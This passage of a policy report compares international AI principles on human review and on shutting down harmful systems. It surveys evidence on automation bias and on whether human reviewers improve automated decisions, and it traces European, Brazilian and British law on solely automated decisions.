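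Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, points out that under the general law of treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose even before it ratifies. The article gives two reasons for the delay between signing and ratifying. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, consultation between ministries and new domestic rules. Also, once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties would begin to interpret it and monitor how states apply it, which could gradually turn loose wording into shared expectations. A government that signed because the wording was loose may therefore be slow to ratify.

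Even in force, the treaty would leave large gaps. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They must address the risks from private companies, but can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) expects these exemptions to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

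### The American blueprint and the Chinese norms

The United States produced the most detailed governmental text on human alternatives, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Under its fifth and last principle, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", depending on what they could reasonably expect in the context. They should also have timely access to a person if the system fails or makes an error, or if they want to contest its effect on them.

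The Universal Guidelines' memorandum left open whether a credit model has failed if it works as designed but wrongly refuses a loan. Under the Blueprint's last condition, the applicant doesn't need to show a failure, because wanting to appeal is enough. On shutdown, the Blueprint recommends testing systems before use and monitoring them afterward, and says the result may be a decision not to deploy a system or to remove it from use.

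The Blueprint no longer reflects federal policy. It disappeared from the White House website when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, but remains in the archive of the Biden administration's pages. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the same month, but he did not need to revoke the Blueprint because it was a white paper with no legal force. Its influence now depends on whether legislators and agencies borrow from it.

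China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in September 2021, has fewer qualifiers, and the words "as appropriate" do not limit the rights it sets out. Under it, humans should have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service and, at any time, to withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system's operation, so that AI always remains under meaningful human control.

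The Norms are ethical guidance, however, and don't provide a procedure for using the rights. They also don't make clear who the "humans" are. A customer can presumably leave a conversation with a chatbot but not suspend the chatbot for everyone else. Withdrawing from an interaction also doesn't guarantee a human decision, so an applicant who uses the right to leave an automated job interview may not get the job.

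### One biased benefits system under five texts

Suppose a city's benefits office uses a model to choose claims for fraud investigation, and suspends payments during the investigation. The model flags single mothers twice as often as other claimants with equally honest records. Staff can override the model or switch it off at any time. The termination obligation does not apply because nobody has lost control, but the coalition's separate clause against unfair bias does apply. This comparison assumes that each governmental text covers the city.

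| Text | What a wrongly flagged claimant could expect | What should happen to the model |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Information that lets her challenge the output, with nobody named to hear the challenge | The office should be able to override, repair or retire it |
| UNESCO recommendation | A member of staff who can correct the decision, and a human decision first if the harm is hard to reverse | No express duty to stop, but the office cannot justify a use that violates human rights |
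| Council of Europe treaty | Access to a complaint and existing legal safeguards, with human review as an example | The state must address the risk, and consider a ban if it judges the use incompatible with human rights |
| US Blueprint | A person to consider her appeal in good time, and an opt-out "where appropriate" | Removal from use is one possible result of monitoring |
| Chinese Norms | A right to leave the interaction | Humans may suspend it at any time |

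All five at least partly address systems that are harmful but still under human control. EPIC reads the termination obligation broadly, to mean that an unfair or discriminatory system should be shut down. In this respect, its reading is closer to the OECD's trigger than to the coalition's own clause.

None of the five plainly requires the office to switch the model off. UNESCO comes closest, because it recommends that any choice to use AI be justified and that the method not violate human rights. If the bias amounts to unlawful discrimination, an office that knows about it can no longer justify using the model. The Council of Europe treaty would lead to a similar result, since the state's existing duty not to discriminate still applies when software selects the claims. The treaty's explanatory report lists welfare benefits among the uses whose effects states should consider.

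The office could reasonably prefer to repair the model. If the repair takes a week, that is probably better, because a sudden return to manual checks might delay everyone's payments. But the texts do not specify what should happen during a repair that takes a year. The model could keep suspending the wrong people's payments while the office complied with a principle that treats repair and decommissioning as equal options. A rule requiring the office to stop acting on the model's flags until it has fixed the bias would prevent this without interrupting anyone's benefits.

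The office could also deny that there is a problem. The 2024 OECD text refers to "harmful bias", whereas the 2019 version referred to "bias". According to the OECD's report, the principles should target bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or reinforces stereotypes. This clarification is reasonable, since any useful fraud model treats some claims differently from others. But it also lets the office argue that its model has merely identified a group that makes more mistakes on the forms, and the OECD principles don't assign an outside body to decide whether that is true.

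The claimant is badly placed to raise the issue because she sees only her own case, and a successful appeal might restore her money without anyone noticing the pattern.

### Why governments want qualifiers

The main reason governments give for qualified wording is the variety of things that count as AI. The OECD's definition, which the Council of Europe largely copied, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That includes both spam filters and software that advises on prison sentences. The Council of Europe's explanatory report therefore leaves states "a certain margin of flexibility", citing differences between legal systems and the extremely wide range of uses. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article on the 2024 update, argues that non-binding principles let each government proceed at a manageable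 pace and in a way that suits its own conditions. The article counts 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have endorsed the principles.

Other reasons are more strategic. Stoyanova reports that the preparatory study for the treaty listed three advantages of a framework convention, which sets out broad principles, over a convention that gives people specific rights. States would be more willing to be bound by it, and it would avoid both detailed obligations that could be premature and rigid rules that might obstruct innovation. The OECD has similar concerns, and its Recommendation calls for a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate".

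Variety is a good argument against an unqualified right, and the Universal Guidelines concede this by limiting their own right in the memorandum. But it doesn't show that the limits have to be vague. UNESCO deals with the same variety by naming the decisions that need a person, those that are irreversible or matters of life and death. A treaty could have listed benefits, asylum and criminal justice in the same way.

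The argument that weaker wording would make states more willing to join is harder to judge. The treaty attracted a respectable 21 signatures in two years, and might have attracted fewer with a firm right to human review. But only the EU has ratified it, so the weaker wording does not yet bind any state. If governments hesitate mainly because ratification is slow, removing the right did little to help.

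Civil-society critics object that qualifiers let an organisation judge its own conduct. Under the OECD principles, the company that profits from a system may also decide whether an off switch is appropriate, whether the harm is undue and whether a shutdown is needed. The company may judge honestly, but a claimant who disagrees has no text to cite. A right without exceptions would at least force the company to explain why it had not complied.

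They also object to how the treaty was negotiated. Stoyanova cites the complaint that the involvement of non-member states such as the United States weakened the safeguards and led to the exclusion of civil society. The explanatory report records that 68 civil-society and industry representatives took part as observers. Both accounts may be accurate, because the negotiators also worked in smaller drafting groups whose sessions were confidential. Because of that confidentiality, the public record doesn't show which government asked to remove the right to human review.

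Stoyanova agrees that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection, but does not think that abstract obligations are necessarily weak. The treaty must be read together with human rights law, and its principles can help courts develop that law, so a judge might one day derive a duty of human review from the principle of dignity or oversight. This is a reasonable defence of the treaty as a long-term project, but it offers little to someone whose payments stopped last month and who needs a rule that the benefits office will follow before any court has interpreted the treaty.

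### What the counts measure

Supporters of both provisions sometimes cite the number of principles documents that include them. The best-known count is *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center analysed 36 prominent documents. It found human control in 69% of them, but that theme combines several ideas. Only 13 documents (36%) called for human review of automated decisions, and three (8%) called for an ability to opt out of them. Most of the apparent agreement is therefore on human control in a more general sense.

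The sample was a selection of prominent documents, so the percentages do not describe AI principles in general. It included both the OECD and G20 principles, which share most of their text. With 36 documents, counting one text twice can shift a percentage by almost three points.

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2023), a newer and much larger review, sorted the contents of 200 guidelines into 17 principles. None of the 17 is specifically human review or human control. Documents that call for either would be spread across categories such as autonomy, accountability and "human-centeredness", so the results do not show how common human review has become and cannot be compared with the earlier 36%.

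Counting policies has similar limits. The OECD's 2024 report concluded that governments had made progress in implementing every one of its principles, based largely on a database of 1,020 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions that national officials update twice a year. Under the human-rights principle, it acknowledged that governments had mostly issued non-binding guidelines. Its examples for the safety principle include a planned inventory of national data in Türkiye, laws on self-driving cars and Canada's mandatory impact assessments, which must be published before a federal system goes into use. The database records the policies governments have announced, but not how many people got a human review or how many systems agencies withdrew.

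Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy tries to come closer to measuring performance. Its yearly CAIDP Index, also known as the *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index*, scores countries on 12 metrics, with a full point for yes and half a point for a partial yes. Three metrics record whether a country has endorsed the OECD or G20 principles, the UNESCO recommendation and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and three more record whether it is implementing them. Others cover public participation in AI policy, public access to the policies, an independent body for AI oversight, a legal right to algorithmic transparency, and whether national policy includes goals such as fairness and accountability. In the 2023 edition, the twelfth metric was support for resolutions on AI by the world's data protection authorities.

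The index's main strength is that it scores endorsement and implementation separately. China and Canada both earn the point for endorsing the OECD or G20 principles, but they can differ on the next metric, implementation. That metric is much harder to score because researchers have to judge a whole country's conduct against a text full of qualifiers. A government that has never ordered anyone to retire an AI system might have ignored principle 1.4(b), or might have found no system that needed retiring.

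The index also has no metric for either of the coalition's two provisions, so a country earns no points specifically for giving residents a right to human review of every automated decision or for requiring operators to shut down systems they cannot control. To learn how well a country protects a benefits claimant, someone would have to look at its courts, its appeal offices and the record of which systems its agencies have shut down.

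## Does review by a person improve automated decisions?

The Universal Guidelines and most of the governmental principles assume that a person who reviews an automated decision will catch its mistakes. Huq expected reviewers to also overturn correct decisions. Unlike the argument over dignity, this dispute is largely about facts, and researchers have collected much evidence on it since 2018.

Review makes decisions more accurate only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces, which depends on the model's accuracy as well as the reviewer's. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer who catches half of the 100 mistakes but also overturns 6% of the correct decisions fixes 50 mistakes and introduces 54, so the decisions become slightly less accurate. If the model gets only 700 cases right, the same reviewer fixes 150 mistakes and introduces 42.

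### Undue trust and undue overriding

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. It causes errors of omission, as when a nurse ignores a patient's grey face because the monitor has not sounded an alarm, and errors of commission, as when she gives a drug that the software recommends although the chart records an allergy to it. Reviewers can also overrule a machine too often, or selectively, when its advice conflicts with their preferences.

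Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues observed both failures in a large experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public do timed addition and decide how much of a loan to repay, then used the results to train two models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and the "fair" one did not. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these participants. Some decided alone, and others had advice from one of the models. The researchers told those with advice which model it came from, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

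The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without advice, they slightly favoured women. With the fair model they favoured neither gender, and with the discriminatory model they discriminated against women. Even when a model clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Their own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices just as much with a model as without one.

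The experiment paid people for picking applicants who performed well, not for treating applicants equally, so they had little reason to resist the generic model, which was also the more accurate of the two. This is a limitation, but it may be realistic, since professionals said in follow-up interviews that they represented their employer's point of view and would put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. The European Commission, whose researchers led the study, concluded in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. It recommended continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

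### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green of the University of Michigan had reached a harsher conclusion in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that require or recommend a human role when governments use algorithms. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so his criticism applies to people checking individual cases, not to an operator's general ability to monitor a system or switch it off. He found three approaches to human oversight among them.

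| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Any token human involvement avoids the rule, and most high-stakes public systems already have a person making the final decision |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | Guidance that judges need not follow a risk score | People tend to override algorithms in harmful ways |
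| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The documents don't define "meaningful", and the measures they suggest rarely improve decisions |

Most of Green's evidence comes from studies of people who receive algorithmic advice. They often reject accurate recommendations and accept inaccurate ones, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one, and Green cites an old observation that organisations install an automated system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it.

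Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that may never change a sentence is useless. If it may change one, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough, and letting judges keep their discretion does not show that it was.

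Oversight rules also shift blame onto lower-level staff. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The drafters proposed the right to a human decision to ensure accountability, but the person held accountable may be the one with the least control over the system.

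Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, showing that the use crosses no red line, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that the decision does not need more individual discretion than an algorithm allows. If the agency wants staff to check the algorithm, it would have to provide experimental evidence that they can. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report before the agency could start. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep recording how staff used and overrode the algorithm.

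The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, since an agency that promises human review ought to know whether its reviewers can do the job. But it doesn't help a claimant whose file contains somebody else's criminal record. She needs a person who will correct it this week, and even careful prior approval by a city council doesn't give her one. An agency could seek prior approval and also provide someone to correct errors. Green's conclusion about review after the event is also less well supported than the rest of his argument, because he relies mainly on experiments with people who saw advice before deciding. In an appeal, the reviewer may receive a reason or a document that neither the reviewer nor the algorithm had before.

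### Volunteers and professionals

The studies in which reviewers perform worst often use people with little reason to care about the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the others. The comparison is small, but it is a reason to give field studies more weight than laboratory ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as mostly conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

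*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university. Admissions officers read each of 19,545 applications alongside a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two models of about equal accuracy and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. If officers had simply followed the score, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores would have done better.

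Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing admissions officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the margin of error extends to about one percentage point, a quarter of these applicants' roughly 4% chance of admission, so the result does not rule out a substantial effect. Still, the officers clearly did not treat the score as decisive. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university had told them to use the score to decide where to focus their attention.

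However, reviewers who decide independently of the score do not necessarily make better decisions. Lee and colleagues describe a Kentucky bail reform that set a recommended default for judges based on a risk score. Judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations, apparently because they make good use of information that the algorithm lacks.

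*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms that used a job test to screen applicants. Where managers appeared to make more exceptions to the test's results, the people they hired were worse on average. This is a correlation, and the exceptions may not be the cause, since managers may make more of them when good applicants are scarce.

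People can have good reasons to depart from a score. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high scores. A researcher who counts only reoffending will record this leniency as an error, but a judge may think young people deserve less punishment.

### Where review helped

The best evidence for human judgement comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child abuse or neglect, and hotline staff decide which families to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it misstated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Another study of the county found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black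 and white children were selected for investigation, and that workers' judgement reduced the gap to 9%.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured outcomes for children in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers in a Colorado county decided each weekday morning which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of entering foster care. When teams had access to the score, injury-related hospital admissions among the children fell by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams also investigated low-risk Black children less often, but this result is less certain because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

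The teams did not get these results by following the score. They did best on complicated cases, and their notes suggest that the score let them concentrate on what had changed instead of searching through the family's history. They also had information that the algorithm lacked, such as what the caller had just reported.

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, so it shows directly that the algorithm helped the workers. It gives only indirect evidence that the workers improved on the algorithm, which is what matters for a right to a human decision. Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated how it would have done. They found that workers with the score would probably have outperformed the algorithm alone, both in protecting children and in treating groups equally, but this estimate depends on more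 assumptions than the comparison between teams.

### Reasons, time and power

Many policies propose to help reviewers by explaining the machine's output, but this often backfires. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. Explaining what a model might be getting wrong may work better. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without relevant expertise to make parole decisions. They constructed the candidates' profiles so that criminal histories were the same across races and sexes. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic showing how biased the AI was towards an ethnic group.

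With the graphic, participants' decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. But they were only marginally fairer than when participants saw the recommendations without the graphic. The researchers had deliberately balanced those recommendations, so much of the improvement may have come from good advice. The bias figures were also simulated. The experiment therefore suggests that a warning can make people more careful about their own prejudices, but not that they can detect a biased machine.

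The timing of the AI's advice also seems to matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged mock defendants and saw supposed AI advice either before or after giving their own judgement. Wrong advice harmed their judgements more when it came first. An office could easily apply this by hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own, though she would then have to read the whole file, and the office would save less time.

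Extra effort and time pressure can also make review worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants under time pressure did not follow wrong AI advice more often, but when they followed it they relied on it more heavily, so their mistakes were worse. Nevada's plan to have referees check a drafted ruling in five minutes would combine time pressure with corrections that take extra effort.

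Withholding doubtful predictions from the reviewer has mixed effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, accurate AI predictions raised the accuracy of treatment decisions from 76% to 81%. Withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong limited the harm from bad advice, but the clinicians then missed more cases. Sargeant and colleagues, who prefer warnings to withholding, acknowledge that it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions in practice.

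Much less is known about the effect of a reviewer's power, although "meaningful" review depends on it. The Allegheny staff overrode wrong scores even though they needed permission, which suggests that a modest obstacle does not stop experienced people. A junior clerk who has to explain every disagreement to a manager may behave differently. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of how observers assign responsibility for legal decisions, proposes experiments that vary a reviewer's actual power to inspect, reject or revise a recommendation while keeping the AI the same.

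### What people on the receiving end want

People may want a human decision even if it is no more accurate. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and roughly two in three did not want to apply for jobs where AI had any part in hiring. Such surveys don't show whether people object to machines themselves or to the mistakes they expect from them.

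Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. Each system had randomly chosen features, including who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether applicants could appeal to a person.

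A human role in the decision made people 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had a statistically indistinguishable effect of 28 or 29 points. Human review on appeal added 16 points, the option of a human evaluation from the start added 13, and an independent audit for bias added 7.

Applicants valued an appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 10% as when it was 30%, and they valued a human role in the decision slightly less, if anything, at 30%. If they had wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants probably value procedure partly for its own sake. This fits older research in which people thought a process fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the result. It also gives some support to the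 argument from dignity, because it suggests that people feel the lack of a hearing as a loss in itself.

However, the job seekers were choosing between hypothetical systems with free, instant appeals, and they were not told how often appeals succeeded. Some may have assumed that a company that offers appeals is more careful. They also only slightly preferred a system in which a person decides on every application to one in which the AI first screens people out and no human sees the applications it rejects. Many respondents may therefore have been reacting to the word "human" more than to what the human would do.

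Studies of lending have had different results. In one, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. In another, adding a human supervisor did not make the decision seem fairer. Reviews of research on fairness have found that procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because they varied how often a system erred and not whether the respondent was rejected. If it holds for automated decisions, the people who lost will want a human appeal the most, as Huq feared, but they are also the ones who have to accept the result.

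These preferences are a good reason to offer human review, but they also make Green's criticism more troubling. If people value an appeal without knowing whether it works, an institution can get them to accept a bad system by adding a reviewer who never changes a decision. The job seekers gave the least weight to the bias audit, although auditors can find patterns that no single applicant or reviewer could see.

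### What would settle the matter

An institution that offers review could begin by publishing how often its reviewers overturn automated decisions. A low rate may mean that the system is accurate, that reviewers defer to it, or that few people appeal. But successful appeals set a minimum for the number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) apply this reasoning to social media companies in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, promises that no more than 3% of removals will be wrong, and later reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. It has conceded an error rate of at least 4.7%, and has broken its promise even if a third of those reversals were themselves mistakes. This holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only add to the total.

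Agarwal and colleagues work for Meta, and their theoretical paper uses no data from any platform. Their method requires the company to set a target in advance. They note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy or require them to set a target. A benefits office could use the same method if it had to state beforehand how many wrongful refusals it would tolerate.

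Overturn rates don't measure how often reviewers replace correct decisions with wrong ones. To count these errors, an institution would have to take a random sample of cases, including ones nobody appealed, and have a separate team decide them without seeing what the machine or the first reviewer concluded. It could then compare error rates before and after review. This method works better for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a claimant earned the amount on file, than for questions where people disagree about what a correct decision is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company that sells hiring software and an employer that uses it may have different ideas of fairness, in which case it is unclear whose the reviewer should apply.

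Randomised trials could show which kinds of review are worth paying for. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing at least three groups: people who decide alone, people who see the AI's prediction, and people who see the prediction with reasons tied to the evidence. It also recommends recording how long they take and how serious their errors are. Such a trial would need a further group of cases that the machine decides alone, which Grimon and Mills could not include. Letting the machine decide alone would be hard to defend in child abuse cases, but easier for small refunds or parking appeals, provided that anyone who lost could still ask for a person to review the decision.

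Agencies can run such tests as part of their ordinary work. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals used to select 5% to 10% of its draft decisions at random for an extra quality review, so researchers could compare the reviewed cases with the rest. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. People both wrote and reviewed these drafts, so a review can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The board could not have known that this review was failing without the comparison.

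## How far the law grants a human decision

Legislators protected people from automated decisions long before anyone tested whether human review improves those decisions. France did so in 1978, forty years before the Universal Guidelines, and the European Union followed in 1995. Most later laws apply only when software makes the whole decision, so an institution can often avoid them by giving a person some part in it. Brazil and the United Kingdom have since weakened their rules, California narrowed its rules before adopting them, and the EU is considering changes to its own. Governments have usually defended these changes by citing the cost to business.

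### The French statute and the 1995 directive

The French data protection act of January 1978 set stricter limits on courts than on public offices and companies. No court could base a judgement of someone's conduct on automated processing that produced a profile of that person. Public offices and companies could use such a profile, as long as it was not the only basis for their decision. A judge who gave a risk score some weight alongside other evidence would therefore have broken the law, but a bank manager who did the same would not.

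The EU adopted only the weaker rule. Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered decisions that evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work, and that significantly affected the person. In explaining its 1992 draft, the European Commission worried that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abandon her own responsibility. The Commission was describing automation bias in people who rely on machines, and a rule about solely automated decisions does not apply to them.

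Member states also read the article differently. In Britain, under the 1998 Data Protection Act, people had to claim the right by writing to a company and telling it not to make solely automated decisions about them. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that calculating a credit score was not a decision if a person at the bank still made the final choice. The ruling let credit agencies say they had made no decision, and banks could still say they had not calculated the score.

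### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

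The article's three exceptions let an organisation leave a decision entirely to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. They cover a lot, because many of the decisions people complain about concern a contract, such as a loan, a job or an insurance policy.

How widely the contract exception applies depends on what "necessary" means. Data protection authorities have read the word narrowly since 2018, and do not consider automation necessary if the organisation could achieve the same purpose in a less intrusive way. They accept that volume may sometimes make human involvement impractical, so a lender with a hundred thousand applications a week can argue that it has no realistic alternative, whereas a lender with ten can have someone read them.

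An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still, at a minimum, let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. It normally has a month to respond. These safeguards are close to the most defensible reading of the Universal Guidelines' second clause, but Article 22, unlike the Guidelines, is enforced by regulators and courts.

The text of Article 22 left open whether it only lets people object to solely automated decisions or prohibits those decisions outside the exceptions. Under the first reading, a lender can automate everything and deal with the few who complain, while under the second it needs a justification before it automatically refuses anyone.

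### What counts as "solely"

The EU Court of Justice answered that question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, much as the German court had held in 2014.

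The Court disagreed and ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, since SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it.

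Under this test, a lender can still argue that the score is one factor among several. The best evidence against that argument would be the lender's own records. In the SCHUFA case, the German court that referred the questions had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that often lends to people with low scores would have a stronger argument.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already dealt with a different way of avoiding Article 22 in three judgments of April 2023 about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber's software had flagged several drivers for fraud, and the company closed their accounts. Uber said that a team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown what its employees had done or what qualified them to do it, and concluded that their involvement was little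 more than symbolic. It treated dismissals of this kind as solely automated and required Uber to explain them.

The other two judgments were about transparency. The court found that some of the software that allocated rides, set pay and estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud also made automated decisions with significant effects. It largely rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding an explanation. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not fully complied in the case of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

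The Amsterdam judgments partly answer Green's complaint that token human involvement is enough to get around such rules. Uber could not rely on a token reviewer once a court had examined what the reviewer did. But the drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group, which most people who lose an account or a loan do not have. The judgments also don't cover reviewers who have the training, time and authority to disagree but hardly ever do, which the experiments on automation bias suggest is common.

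In February 2025 the Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had applied to her data. A formula would not be enough, and if the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court has to weigh the claim.

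### Brazil and the United Kingdom

Brazil's data protection law, passed in August 2018, included a right to request review "by a natural person" of solely automated decisions. President Michel Temer deleted those words by provisional measure that December, before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore the requirement in a milder form that would have let the data protection authority take account of a company's size and the amount of data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, and Congress did not override the veto.

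Bolsonaro's veto message said that compulsory human review would make the business models of many companies unworkable, especially start-ups. It also predicted that lenders would assess risk less well, which would affect the supply and price of credit and even inflation. The argument about credit has some merit, because an hour of an employee's time could cost more than a lender earns on a very small loan. The rest is hard to believe, since only people who asked would have got a review and the authority could have made allowances for start-ups. Under current law, a Brazilian can still ask for a review, but a company may have another program carry it out. In December 2024, the Senate passed an AI bill that included human review for high-risk systems.

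Britain has kept a right to human intervention but lifted most of the prohibition on solely automated decisions. In 2021 a government taskforce of three Conservative MPs recommended abolishing Article 22, which had remained in British law after Brexit. It argued that the article made automation burdensome and impractical because organisations had to keep a manual process running alongside the automatic one. The government at the time rejected outright abolition, and the eventual compromise was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, passed under a Labour government.

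Under the Act, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to leave a significant decision to software. It can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which is roughly the test the Amsterdam court reached without a statutory definition.

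The change is modest for loans, because lenders could already rely on the contract exception. It matters more where there is no contract. Under the old rule, a charity that gives hardship grants could not easily let software refuse applicants. Now it can, provided a person reviews the refusal on request.

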